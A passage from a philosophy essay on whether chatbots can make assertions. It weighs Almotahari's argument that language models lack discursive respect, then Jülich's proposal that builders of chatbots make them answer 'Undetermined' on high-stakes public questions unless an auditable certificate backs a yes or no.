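Almotahari argues that chatbots can't make assertions because conversation requires a kind of respect they lack. He defines discursive respect for a conversational partner as a disposition to give proper weight to that person's goal in the conversation, and to act accordingly. If Ana asks Emma about the last train, Emma shows this respect by trying to give her a relevant, informative and true answer. The argument is as follows:

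1. Cooperative speakers have discursive respect for their partners.
2. Present-day language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To make assertions, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

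Lies are compatible with the fourth and fifth premises, because liars have the ability and misuse it. Almotahari supports the second premise, which is the most original, by arguing that partners in a joint activity owe each other respect, since anyone who benefits from a partner's respect without returning it is freeloading. You owe a friend an apology or an explanation if you walk away while she is mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. So the chatbot can't have been showing you discursive respect, or you would have owed it some in return.

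Small children are an obvious problem for Almotahari's view, since adults can talk with them without expecting the same consideration back. He replies that adults act as caretakers in such conversations, and that children make assertions in the everyday sense but not in his technical sense. Another objection is that people can learn from a reliable chatbot even if it doesn't respect them. Almotahari accepts this, but thinks the chatbot then passes on knowledge as a clock or an animal's alarm call does, not by giving its word.

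Almotahari's argument is weakest where it infers what a chatbot is disposed to do from what people owe it. Almotahari suggests that people owe discursive respect only to creatures that disrespect can harm, for example by making them feel small. But the definition of discursive respect doesn't mention vulnerability to harm. A system could always weigh Ana's goal correctly and answer accordingly, and she might still owe it nothing because rudeness can't hurt it. Almotahari could reply that this wouldn't be real respect, since real respect creates obligations. The argument would then depend, like Butlin and Viebahn's, on whether anything can be bad for a model, and the example of closing the tab would add little independent evidence.

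Building on Dummett's comparison with chess, Almotahari also argues that understanding truth involves knowing how to use the concept to choose what to assert. Almotahari holds that this knowledge requires discursive respect, which models lack, so they don't understand what it is for an English sentence to be true. This requirement seems too strong. A con artist needs a firm grasp of truth to choose his falsehoods well, but he doesn't need to respect his victims. Almotahari can reply that the con artist is at least capable of respect, but that unused capacity doesn't explain how he tells true sentences from false ones.

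### Rules for the people who build chatbots

A company can have duties about what its chatbot outputs even if the chatbot has none. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes a rule of this kind for subjects that affect people's health, liberty, legal status or public debate. A system may answer yes or no only if it can produce a certificate, a record of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined".

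In Jülich's main example, a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary corruptly awarded oil leases. Under the definition set by the institutions responsible for the chatbot, the secretary committed serious corruption if he awarded a lease on favourable terms, received at least $500,000, and did the first in exchange for the second. At first, the records suggest a payment of between $300,000 and $800,000 and don't establish an exchange, so the chatbot must answer "Undetermined" and list what is missing. Later, a congressional committee finds there was an exchange, and new documents put the payment between $760,000 and $840,000. Once the records also establish the favourable terms and the receipt of the money, the chatbot may answer yes.

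An artificial speaker may answer "no" only if it has grounds for ruling out every way the secretary could have met the definition of corruption, not just because nobody has proved corruption.

This is stricter than most proposed rules for human speakers, since people can know many things without being able to show their grounds. Jülich argues that journalists and experts can answer for their claims afterwards, under their own names, whereas a machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly answerable for it in this way. A good record of accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the citizen nothing to challenge in the particular case. The drawback is that the system will often decline to answer. To guarantee a certified yes or no every time, builders would need a procedure that settles every case the system covers, and they seldom have one for contested public questions.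 The proposal also requires someone to have already picked out each claim and defined a test for it, which is difficult in open-ended conversation.

Jülich says that the constraint does not depend on whether language models can make assertions. Although he words it as a rule about what a system may say, it works like the rule about overloaded lifts. Engineers can build a chatbot that never gives a verdict without a certificate, but they and their employers are the ones who comply with the rule or break it. The certificate can't be held responsible for the answer either. A citizen who accepts all the evidence can still ask why the threshold is $500,000, and the institutions that set it have to defend it.

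The two parts of commitment that Marsili distinguishes could therefore fall to different parties. A chatbot can often respond to challenges by giving its grounds or withdrawing its answer. The railway can bear the blame for a false answer if it has presented the chatbot as a source of train times. If Ana misses her train, she can complain that the railway let the chatbot answer questions about departures without making sure it used the current timetable.
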